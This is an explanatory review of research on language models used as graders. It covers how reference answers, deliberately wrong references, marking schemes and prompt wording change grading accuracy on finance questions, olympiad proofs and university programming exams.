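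Human references might help for reasons other than being correct. They could be clearer or better organised than a model's, or a judge might simply grade more carefully when it has something to compare. The researchers behind *No Free Labels* tested this with four other kinds of prompt, on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. These are the kappas from the 2025 version, again split by whether the judge had answered correctly itself:

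| Reference in the prompt | All | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Reference for a different question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The difference between the human references and the confirmed GPT-4o references was not statistically significant. A reference for a different question was about as useful as no reference. So a reference mainly needs to be correct and match the question, and it makes little difference who wrote it.

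The researchers conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own, which is usually less work. But this comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer. A reference matters most on the questions GPT-4o got wrong, and for those somebody has to write a reference or correct GPT-4o's answer.

The wrong references harmed grading the most. The researchers made them by changing a fact or a step in the human reference so that the final answer changed but the style did not. Every correct response conflicts with such a reference, as does every wrong response that doesn't make the same mistake, and the prompt tells the judge that the reference is always correct. The judges accepted few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones. An unrelated reference gives the judge nothing to compare the response with, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

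The last column supports this explanation. On questions the judges could not answer, a wrong reference was no worse than none (kappa of 0.24 and 0.22), because the judges made few correct judgments for it to override. On questions they could answer, a wrong reference reduced kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. GPT-4o sometimes identified a reference as wrong and overruled it, but most judges usually followed the wrong reference.

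Wrong references also hurt judges in other subjects. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that, for one group of answers, the judges' mean absolute error was about 0.04 to 0.12 of the available marks, whether or not they were given a correct solution. When they were given a deliberately false solution, the error was 0.29 to 0.60. The judges apparently knew enough physics to grade these answers without a reference, so a reference could only make their grading worse.

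*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the inputs AI agents pass to software tools. When only one value in the reference was changed, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two of the three benchmarks, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. A wrong reference can therefore make a judge too strict, and it can also make the judge too generous if candidates make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference.

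A judge that writes its own references is at particular risk of accepting its own wrong answers. In *No Free Labels*, judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them. This self-preference appeared with every kind of reference. It was especially strong when the judge had no reference, and the researchers report that it was even stronger when the judge used its own. This makes sense because the judge is then comparing its response with another answer it wrote, and any error is likely to be in both.

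Human references reduced the difference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had earlier found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. They had also noticed that models could accurately grade answers to a question they had failed to answer themselves, once they had a reference.

### Leniency without a reference

The model by Chen and colleagues predicts that an ignorant judge should be strict. It would disagree with most correct responses, and on questions with many possible answers it would rarely make the same mistake as a wrong one. Weaker judges in fact tend to do the opposite and accept far too much. The solar cell test gives the error rates for three judges, with the computed answer (the key) and without it:

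| Judge | Wrong responses accepted, with key | Without key | Correct responses rejected, with key | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 16.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 22.4% |

Of all the responses, 20.4% were correct. Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B passed 62.1% of the responses and Qwen3-14B passed 48.4%. Both ranked the system that answered from memory alone as the best of six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B had written all the responses, so the two judges may have accepted its invented numbers for the same reason that it produced them.

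Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, rejected almost a third of the correct responses. These errors partly offset the wrong responses it accepted, so its overall pass rate of 23.0% was close to the true figure even though many of its individual verdicts were wrong. It was also lenient when the candidate system had queried the database directly, accepting 46.6% of the wrong answers, probably because a precise figure from a database looks reliable even if the query was faulty.

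Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found, in three languages, that judges gave too much credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this was the largest effect they observed and may not be typical. On a subset that people had also marked, the changed verdicts generally agreed with the human judgments.

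Lenient judges give scores that cluster near the top of a numerical scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had them score every response separately. Two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

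This makes it hard to tell responses apart. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B scored the preferred response higher in 38.9% of pairs, gave both responses the same score in 44.2%, and scored the preferred response lower in 16.9%.

The researchers suggest that judges are generous because most responses look good in isolation. A fluent answer with a wrong number in it shows few signs of error, and a reference gives the judge a specific number to compare it with. Their experiment does not test this explanation, since it had no version with references. A rejected response can also deserve a 7, because it only had to be worse than the other one. Another possible cause of the generosity is that judges repeat the candidate's error in their own working, as GPT-4 did with the bookshop sum.

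### Annotators who saw the same reference

The large gains in *No Free Labels* may come partly from shared conventions, as in the experiments by Thakur and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, because the annotators also had the human references. Their guidelines told them to grade "as if the reference is correct", even if they found an error in it. They had to mark a response incorrect if its final answer differed from the reference, or if its intermediate steps differed, even when the final answer was right.

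BFF-Bench has an example of such a convention in a question that asks for the loan-to-value ratio of one class of a large loan. This ratio is ordinarily the balance of that class divided by the value of the assets behind the loan. The reference answer first subtracts 20.35 million dollars from the value, because that part of the deal stays with the lender, and gets 34.53%. Dividing by the full value gives 33.26%. A judge without the reference might well accept 33.26%, but the annotators had to mark it wrong.

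*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers to factual questions against references accepted 5 incorrect answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. Annotators and a judge who share an incomplete reference would make the same errors.

Some of the evidence in *No Free Labels* is less exposed to this problem. The confirmed GPT-4o references raised the kappa from 0.46 to 0.61, even though they were different texts from the ones the annotators used. This only partly addresses the problem, because people confirmed those references in the same marking process, so they probably follow the same conventions.

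The judges were also doing more than matching text. Simple programs that chose whichever of two responses was more similar to the human reference reached a kappa of at most 0.38. With the same reference, the weakest judge reached 0.50 and the strongest 0.87.

The solar cell test needs no human annotators, because the correct answers follow from the database. The key also determined which responses counted as correct, so the kappa of 0.982 mostly shows that Claude Opus 5.5 can apply a key. Its poor result without the key is more informative, though this partly reflects grading conventions, since the judge then had no information on how close a number had to be. A median had to be within 5%, and for the highest value in the literature a response also had to cite the right paper. But an unknown tolerance can hardly explain why Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers from the system that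 worked from memory.

The claim that a reference supplies knowledge the judge lacks therefore does not depend on the annotators in *No Free Labels*. The size of the gain in that paper is less certain, and is probably larger than an examiner who accepted any defensible answer would find.

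## Olympiad proofs marked out of seven

A finance question has one correct total, so the judges in *No Free Labels* only had to pass or fail each response. A proof is harder to mark because it can be partly right. Olympiad examiners give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7, and two examiners who agree on every error can still disagree about how many points the rest deserves. Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme each help a judge score proofs this way.

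The ProofBench test set has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, 435 in total, and people with experience of the Putnam or a national olympiad scored them. The average score was about 2.4 out of 7, and even the strongest model earned 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Most of the marking therefore consists of deciding how much credit an unsuccessful attempt deserves.

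### A marking scheme for one problem

The second problem of the 2025 USAMO concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some smaller degree $k$, every polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has a coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It starts by showing that the case $n = k + 1$ is enough. Dividing $P$ by each of its $n$ linear factors $(x + r_i)$ in turn then gives $n$ polynomials, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. The zero cannot be the first or last coefficient, so there are only $n - 2$ places for it, and two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same place, say at $x^m$. These two polynomials have all but one of their factors in common. If $b_m$ and $b_{m-1}$ are coefficients of the product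 of the common factors, then

$$r_1 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r_2 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0$$

Since $r_1 \neq r_2$, both coefficients are zero. But a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots, a contradiction.

The marking scheme puts a price on each of these steps:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to $n = k + 1$ | 1 |
| Show that two polynomials have a zero in the same place | 2 |
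| Deduce two consecutive zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove that this rules out distinct real roots | 2 (1 for a partial proof) |

The rubric also includes deductions. For example, a proof that doesn't justify the reduction can earn at most 6, and one with a minor gap, such as never using $r_1 \neq r_2$, loses one point. The rubric lists things that look like progress but earn no credit, including naming theorems, checking particular examples, and pointing out that the roots are not zero.

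If a candidate completes the first three steps and asserts the last fact without proof, the solution earns 5 under the scheme. Without the scheme, a competent judge might give it a 3 because the argument is incomplete, or a 6 because the last fact is true and has a short proof.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions. During development, two experts rated 36 schemes from 0 to 3, and both gave 35 of them at least a 2. They complained, among other things, that the schemes often gave credit for merely stating a lemma and that partial credit followed the steps of the official solution too closely.

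### What the scheme and the solution each added

Six judges marked the proofs with four versions of the prompt. The version with neither aid still had a general scale, on which a 3 or 4 means partial progress and a 7 means a complete proof. These are the mean absolute errors (MAE), in points out of seven:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
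| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

On average, the scheme alone reduced the error by 0.94 points and the reference solution alone by 0.33. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error fell more than any other judge's with the scheme but hardly fell with the solution.

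Because the proofs are mostly poor, a judge that gave every one of them zero would have an error of about 2.4. Without either aid, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both did worse than that, and DeepSeek-R1 still did worse when given the reference solution. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Ma and colleagues tested separately, had an error of at least 3.19 with every prompt, nearly all of it from marking too high.

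Ma and colleagues state that context improves every metric for every judge. This is true of MAE when the comparison is with giving the judge neither the marking scheme nor the reference solution. Their other metrics include one exception, which is within the margin of error. With only the reference solution, the share of DeepSeek-R1's marks within one point of the experts' fell from 33.5% to 30.3%. More context was not always better, since adding the solution to the scheme raised the error of five of the six judges. The increase was negligible for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 but was 0.37 points for GPT-4o.

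The researchers also conclude that the choice of judge matters much more than the context. The table doesn't clearly support this. With the scheme alone, the best and worst judges were 0.81 points apart, less than the average gain from the scheme. DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was also more accurate than GPT-5 without one.

### Strict and flexible instructions

It would be surprising if a correct solution made judges worse, and the wording of the prompts may explain the result instead. Judges given only the scheme are told to follow it exactly, while judges given both aids are told that the scheme is advisory and that valid alternative methods deserve equal credit. The last column of the table therefore differs from the one before it in both the added solution and the instructions.

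A separate test of instruction styles makes it possible to separate them. Three judges received both aids with strict instructions, similar to those in the scheme-only prompt. Each cell gives the MAE, with the bias in brackets:

| Judge | Scheme only, strict | Both, strict | Both, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.069 (−0.381) | 1.095 (−0.304) | 0.964 (−0.008) |
| o4-mini | 1.234 (+0.309) | 1.266 (+0.396) | 1.367 (+0.762) |
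| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.142 (+0.151) | 1.231 (+0.316) | 1.342 (+0.626) |

With strict instructions, giving the judge the reference solution as well as the scheme did not help, and it changed the error by less than 0.1 points. One would expect this if the scheme already outlines the solution. Most of the change in the earlier table came from the flexible instructions.

The flexible instructions raised the marks of all three judges by about the same amount, 0.30 to 0.37 points. With strict instructions, o3 marked too low and the other two too high, so the increase brought o3 almost exactly to the experts' average and moved the others further above it. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can match an unfamiliar method to the right checkpoints, while weaker judges need firmer guidance. But the strict instructions made all three judges, including the weaker ones, worse at ranking the proofs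 of a given problem.

A third style, with minimal guidance on using the two aids, gave errors of 1.04 for o3, 1.36 for o4-mini and 1.42 for Gemini. All these differences are small compared with the effect of having a scheme.

### Why a scheme helps with partial credit

The researchers' explanation is that a judge with neither aid cannot tell how far a proof has progressed. They compared the marks o3 gave with both aids to the marks it gave with neither. Without the aids, o3 marked weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average. It gave strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than it did with the aids.

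This pattern fits the explanation, but other causes would also produce it. A judge that gave every proof a 4 without reading it would also overrate the weak proofs and underrate the strong ones. The marks show that o3 was worse at separating good proofs from bad ones, but they don't show what it was missing.

A reference solution helped only about a third as much as the marking scheme. A judge could use the solution to see how far a proof has got, but the scheme also specifies how many marks each part is worth. The general scale in the other prompts may even have misled the judges. It puts partial progress at 3 or 4, whereas the experts typically gave it between 1 and 3. A judge that followed the scale faithfully would therefore mark many weak proofs too high, however good its mathematics was.

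Some of the gain did come from finding errors. In a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem, o3 with both aids found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. With neither aid, it rated the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs where the two marks differed most, by at least four points, and found that 80% were polished but had fundamental logical errors.

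As with the finance questions, the judge's own ability seems to matter. On problems that o3 could not solve, it marked proofs 1.4 points too high when it had neither aid. But the other two models probably could not solve these problems either, so most of the proofs are weak, and the figure may just reflect the overrating of weak proofs again.

That overrating can be large for proofs by much smaller models. The researchers collected proofs from two such models for 36 problems, and the experts gave about 70% of the proofs zero. With both a rubric and a reference answer, DeepSeek-R1's error on these proofs fell from 3.65 to 0.75, and o3's fell from 1.76 to 0.49. Giving every proof zero would have produced an error of about 0.85, so DeepSeek-R1 needed both aids to do slightly better than that.

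### Replacing the experts' scheme

To see how much of the gain came from o3 using the same scheme as the experts, Ma and colleagues gave it the reference solution but replaced the scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one set of replacements, using the same instructions as for the originals, and o3 wrote another.

| What o3 received | MAE | Marks within one point | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
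| Solution and the experts' scheme | 0.964 | 76.5% | −0.008 |
| Solution and a new scheme by Gemini | 1.156 | 70.0% | +0.219 |
| Solution and a new scheme by o3 | 1.196 | 70.4% | +0.020 |
| Solution only | 1.330 | 65.3% | +0.478 |

The experts' scheme reduced the error by 0.366 points compared with the solution alone. Gemini's new scheme reduced it by 0.174 and o3's by 0.134. So the reduction was less than half as large when the judge and the experts used different schemes. The new Gemini schemes came from the same model and instructions as the originals, so they were probably about as good, but they likely divided the seven points differently.

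The experts could consult an AI-generated assessment of each proof as well as the scheme. If they relied on the AI assessment, their marks would be closer to a language model's for reasons unrelated to the proof's quality.

Even so, o3 with a replacement scheme and the solution was much more accurate than o3 with neither, which had an error of 1.680. With the new Gemini schemes, it also ranked the proofs within a problem about as well as before. The shared scheme seems to have mattered mostly for the exact number of points. This test used only one judge, and the results might differ for weaker judges, which relied more on the scheme.

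### Remaining errors and choosing the best of 16 proofs

The final system, ProofGrader, is o3 with both aids and flexible instructions. It marks each proof five times and takes the median, which gives an error of 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for a single run. Its marks are within one point of the experts' for 77.7% of proofs, while two experts are within one point of each other for 87.5%.

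ProofGrader marks too high about as often as too low. Some of its mistakes come from how it applies the marking scheme. It sometimes gives a high mark to a proof that has all the expected parts in the expected order, even though the central claim is false. It can also penalise one error twice, by withholding the points for a step and then deducting more for the same flaw. Other mistakes concern the proofs themselves. Models often try one approach, abandon it and then write a correct proof, and ProofGrader may take off points for the abandoned attempt, which the experts ignored.

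ProofGrader can also be used to pick the best of several proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts scored all 464. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62, and the choices of a version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. The two systems also differ in their scale, and a judge with only two labels cannot choose between two proofs it considers correct, so the gap between 2.48 and 4.14 doesn't measure the scheme's contribution alone. Among judges that used the full scale, o3 with both the scheme and the solution chose better proofs than o3 with only the solution, and o3 with neither did worst.

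Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, repeated the selection test with two open models and averaged 32 judgments per proof, which should remove most ties. The models picked a correct proof about as often with correct/incorrect verdicts as with marks out of seven. Giving them a reference proof or marking scheme did not improve their choices, and one model chose worse. But only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof to choose, so a few lucky choices could change the result.

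The same researchers also asked judges to pass or fail single proofs, and they describe the gain from a marking scheme as not significant. The results varied greatly between sets of proofs. On the ProofBench proofs, with 6 points as the pass mark, 39% of the proofs that Qwen3-30B passed deserved to pass when it had no scheme, and 61% did when it had one. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 74% to 80%. On 204 other proofs from 2025 competitions, where correct proofs were rarer, the share rose from 23% to 24% for Qwen3-30B and fell from 46% to 44% for GPT-OSS-120B.

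When correct proofs are rare, even a small rate of false passes makes a judge unreliable. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs for the two hardest problems of the 2025 USAMO, all with critical errors, and it passed seven of them. Neither adding the reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer judges on proofs with planted errors. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and added errors designed to lose particular points under the marking scheme, such as a gap in the logic or a theorem used where it doesn't apply. Two experts marked the 48 proofs in the resulting set, Trojan-Bench, and the agreement between them was a weighted kappa of 0.76.

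The study covers 20 models, and 14 judges marked the proofs both with the scheme and solution ("Full") and with neither ("Blind"). Some models appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average for single runs, with the Blind figure before each arrow and the Full figure after it.

| Judge | MAE | Weighted kappa | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 2.15 → 1.38 | 0.40 → 0.63 | −1.41 → −0.62 |
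| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 1.70 → 1.36 | 0.46 → 0.61 | −0.87 → +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.91 → 1.51 | 0.34 → 0.57 | −0.03 → +0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 → 1.51 | 0.44 → 0.56 | −0.60 → +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.06 → 1.62 | 0.37 → 0.47 | +1.57 → +1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 1.65 → 1.62 | 0.50 → 0.51 | −0.61 → +1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 1.80 → 1.79 | 0.35 → 0.45 | −0.42 → +1.35 |
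| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 3.01 → 2.29 | 0.05 → 0.29 | −2.83 → +2.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 2.78 → 2.36 | 0.07 → 0.23 | −2.51 → +2.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.77 → 1.92 | 0.46 → 0.42 | −0.14 → +1.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 → 2.23 | 0.37 → 0.28 | −1.00 → +1.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 → 2.28 | 0.45 → 0.29 | −0.15 → +1.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 → 3.07 | 0.18 → 0.08 | +1.04 → +2.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.14 → 3.10 | 0.04 → 0.06 | +0.80 → +3.06 |

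Most of the stronger judges still improve, but the gain is less dependable than on ProofBench. GPT-5's error fell by 0.15 points here and by 0.65 on ProofBench. Among the models released after the ProofBench judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro clearly benefited from the scheme and solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same error with or without them, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B did worse with them. The smaller differences are weak evidence because the test used 48 proofs from only six problems.

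There is less evidence for more recent models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but every judge in it receives the reference solution, so its main results cannot show how much the solution helps.

The most surprising result, in the bias column, is that the scheme and solution made all six judges stricter on ProofBench but made 13 of the 14 more generous on Trojan-Bench, often by two points or more.

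The way the researchers made the proofs probably explains much of this. A Trojan-Bench proof is an edited copy of a correct solution, so nearly all of it matches the reference that the judge compares it with. The models that wrote the ProofBench proofs did not have the solution, and their failed attempts probably look less like it. Results for one small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, support this explanation. On USAMO proofs with planted errors, the scheme and solution raised its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, from 2.52 to 4.00. On ProofBench they lowered it from 3.16 to 2.29.

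The example of a graded solution in Trojan-Bench's standard Full prompt is unlikely to be the main cause of the high marks, though it could contribute. When Ospanov and colleagues tried two other prompts without the example on four of the judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B remained just as generous.

The researchers attribute the losses to smaller models using a scheme to grade each item separately, which means they can give credit wherever the proof mentions the expected theorem or construction. A judge without a scheme has to weigh the proof as a whole, so a fatal error near the start lowers the mark. In one proof worth 0 points, the opening step sets up the wrong graph, and everything after it depends on that graph. Kimi K2.5 detected the mistake without the scheme and gave the proof an average of 0.69 points over 16 attempts, but it gave full marks all 16 times when it had the scheme and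 solution. GPT-5 Mini detected the wrong graph even with the scheme, but still gave partial credit for later steps that relied on it.

Ospanov and colleagues chose these cases because the differences were unusually large, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. One of the paper's own examples contradicts its claim that larger models do not have this problem. Gemini 3 Pro most often gave a 6 to a proof of the same problem that was also worth 0. It took off points for the wrong definition but gave full credit for the two steps that depended on it.

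Repeating the marking does little to correct such errors, because a judge tends to make the same one each time. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts all agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs. A more successful method has the judge write the best case it can for each score from 0 to 7, then rate how well each case holds up against the proof. If several cases do equally well, the judge gives the lowest of those scores. With the same scheme and solution, this method reduced Gemini 3 Pro's bias from +1.38 to +0.34 and raised its weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. The rule for ties probably accounts for some of the improvement, since it lowers the marks of a judge that was too generous. The method also raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa from 0.30 to 0.57, but made it mark too low, changing its bias from +1.81 to −0.98.

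## University exams graded with parts of the prompt removed

Student work differs from the model-written proofs in ProofBench, and universities usually already have human marks for it. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team based mainly at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. It uses a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Students wrote code for three main questions, worth 35 points in total. One was to build an image classifier from scratch.

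Two human graders marked each student's work independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The closest pair of graders differed by 0.85 points and the furthest apart by 3.55. The researchers compared each judge with the average of the two human totals, which is easier to match than one grader's total because averaging cancels some of the graders' individual errors. A judge with an MAE of 2.61 is therefore somewhat worse than a human grader.

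The researchers repeated most of the tests on a machine learning exam from another course. The exam was worth about 65 points, and 1,038 students took it. The two human graders' scores differed by 5.13 points on average.

### What stayed in the prompt

The judge graded one question at a time. The full prompt had seven parts, and the researchers removed three of them, one at a time:

| Part of the prompt | Removed in some runs? |
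|---|---|
| The question | No |
| The student's code | No |
| The rubric, as a table of tasks and points | No |
| The reference solution | Yes |
| Grading guidelines, from a document for students | Yes (first exam only) |
| A breakdown of every item that can earn points | Yes |
| A sentence giving the judge its role | No, but some runs changed the wording |

Every version of the prompt included the rubric table, so the study cannot show how much a rubric helps. Removing the breakdown only tests whether a second, itemised account of the marks adds anything to the table. No run left out both the reference solution and the breakdown, so the overlap between them is unknown.

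The judges saw the code without its output, because the researchers had removed all training logs, results and plots. No one ran the code during grading, so the judges had to determine whether it would run by reading it.

### The reference solution and the level of the marks

The researchers tested each removal on two Google models, the cheap Gemini Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. They used Gemini 3 Flash to grade only the first 100 students because access was slow. The table gives the MAE in points out of 35, with its 95% confidence interval, followed by the bias.

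| Prompt | Flash-Lite, 570 students | Bias | Gemini 3 Flash, 100 students | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.34 (3.15–3.53) | −1.78 | 1.23 (1.02–1.49) | −0.18 |
| No reference solution | 4.13 (3.83–4.42) | +3.30 | 1.63 (1.32–2.02) | +0.71 |
| No guidelines | 3.34 (3.16–3.52) | −1.42 | 1.60 (1.30–1.93) | +0.79 |
| No breakdown | 3.22 (3.03–3.43) | −1.45 | 1.25 (1.01–1.51) | −0.07 |
| Full, with reasoning | 2.05 (1.89–2.21) | −0.15 | 1.39 (1.18–1.61) | −0.12 |

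Without the reference solution, Flash-Lite's average mark rose by 5.08 points, but its MAE rose by only 0.79 because it went from marking too low to marking too high. The rise in MAE therefore greatly understates the effect on a student near a grade boundary.

Removing the guidelines or the breakdown hardly affected Flash-Lite, probably because the rubric table already contained most of the same information.

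For Gemini 3 Flash, removing either the reference solution or the guidelines raised the error by about 0.4 points. The confidence intervals overlap with that of the full prompt, so the evidence for these increases is weak. But the model graded the same students' work each time, so a paired test could detect a smaller effect than comparing separate intervals can. Even without the reference solution, Gemini 3 Flash was much closer to the human average than the two graders were to each other (they differed by 3.43 points on these 100 students).

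Flash-Lite's error fell by more than a third when it reasoned before answering. Yamauchi and colleagues had found no benefit from reasoning when the prompt already contained a rubric and a reference answer. Grading this exam takes more work than scoring a chat reply, because each question's rubric has 11 to 16 rows to check against the student's code. Gemini 3 Flash did not improve with reasoning, perhaps because it could do these checks without it.

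The researchers also removed the reference solution for three open models from the Qwen family. Each cell shows the MAE, with the bias in brackets:

| Judge | First exam, with reference | First exam, without | Second exam, with reference | Second exam, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 3.34 (−1.78) | 4.13 (+3.30) | 7.53 (+5.98) | 12.46 (+12.16) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 students | 1.23 (−0.18) | 1.63 (+0.71) | 3.87 (+3.04) | 4.35 (+3.51) |
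| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 (−2.70) | 3.60 (+1.29) | 11.12 (+10.44) | 11.96 (+11.53) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.68 (−4.84) | 4.29 (+2.16) | 6.88 (+3.77) | 7.51 (+5.57) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 (−7.35) | 3.12 (−1.56) | 4.57 (−0.21) | 4.73 (+1.20) |

In all ten comparisons, the judge gave higher marks without the reference solution. The effect on accuracy depended on how strict the judge had been. On the first exam, the three Qwen models marked too low with the reference, so higher marks brought them closer to the human graders. On the second exam, four of the five judges marked too high even with the reference, and removing it made this worse.

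A complete solution probably makes a judge stricter because it shows what the student left out. Code that looks sensible may still skip a required step, and the omission is easier to see next to code that includes the step. A solution did not make judges stricter on the edited proofs in Trojan-Bench, which had few such omissions.

### A judge that followed the reference too closely

Removing the reference solution improved Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the most, reducing its error on the first exam from 7.49 to 3.12 points. Habibullah and colleagues attribute this to over-anchoring, in which the judge treats the reference solution as the only acceptable one and deducts points for harmless differences. In its explanations, the judge often penalised students for using different variable names or putting the layers of a neural network in a different order. The researchers did not count how often this happened.

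Over-anchoring is probably not the whole explanation, because other changes to the prompt also helped. Keeping the reference but telling the judge to be lenient reduced its error to 3.95, and removing the guidelines instead reduced it to 5.86. The judge was too strict in general, and the reference was one of several causes.

The improvement did not recur on the second exam, where removing the reference left the error almost unchanged (4.57 and 4.73). With the reference, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a bias of only −0.21 on that exam, so it had no excess strictness to correct. It is unclear why the judge was so much stricter on the first exam, but the computer vision questions may allow more solutions that look different from the official one. An examiner cannot assume that a judge will be equally strict on different exams.

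*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Students in the exam typed commands to manage files and processes, and some exercises built on earlier ones. A student who had correctly created a file in one exercise might use its name in the next, and the judges sometimes marked the second answer wrong because the reference answer used a different name. The judges graded each exercise separately, so they did not have the earlier answer that the file name came from. Giving them the student's earlier answers might solve part of the problem, but the researchers did not try this.

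### One sentence against partial credit

A badly chosen instruction made many open models grade worse even when they had good context. The default prompt for the KAUST exams gives the judge the role of a strict but fair teaching assistant. The researchers replaced this role with three sentences and left the rest unchanged. The first sentence makes the judge a harsh teaching assistant. The second asks for the lowest defensible score whenever work is incomplete, contains bugs or departs from the rubric. The third is "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

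On the first exam, this raised the MAE of 14 of the 17 open models to 8 points or more, about three times the difference between two human graders. Three models gave almost every student zero. To find out which sentence was responsible, the researchers tested them separately on three models. These are the MAEs:

| Judge | Default role | Harsh role only | Harsh role and lowest score | Harsh role and no partial credit | All three |
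|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

A judge that gives everyone zero has an MAE of 26.04, since the average human mark was 26.04. Adding the sentence against partial credit to the harsh role was enough to make Mistral and Llama give everyone zero. The harsh tone mattered much less, as Mistral still had an MAE of 25.05 with the role of a "fair" assistant when the prompt contained the other two sentences.

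One possible cause is that the instructions conflict. The rubric awards points for each part of a task, but the new sentence forbids this when the code does not run. Some models seem to have followed one instruction in their comments and the other in their scores. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student's answer to the first question a score of 0 after listing credit for individual steps that added up to 10 points. Both human graders gave the same answer 12 out of 12.

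The researchers checked how common this was for two judges. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on the first question but awarded some credit in its comments to 86 of them. Qwen3-Coder-30B did the same for 152 of the 357 students it gave zero. Most of the zeros had no such obvious contradiction.

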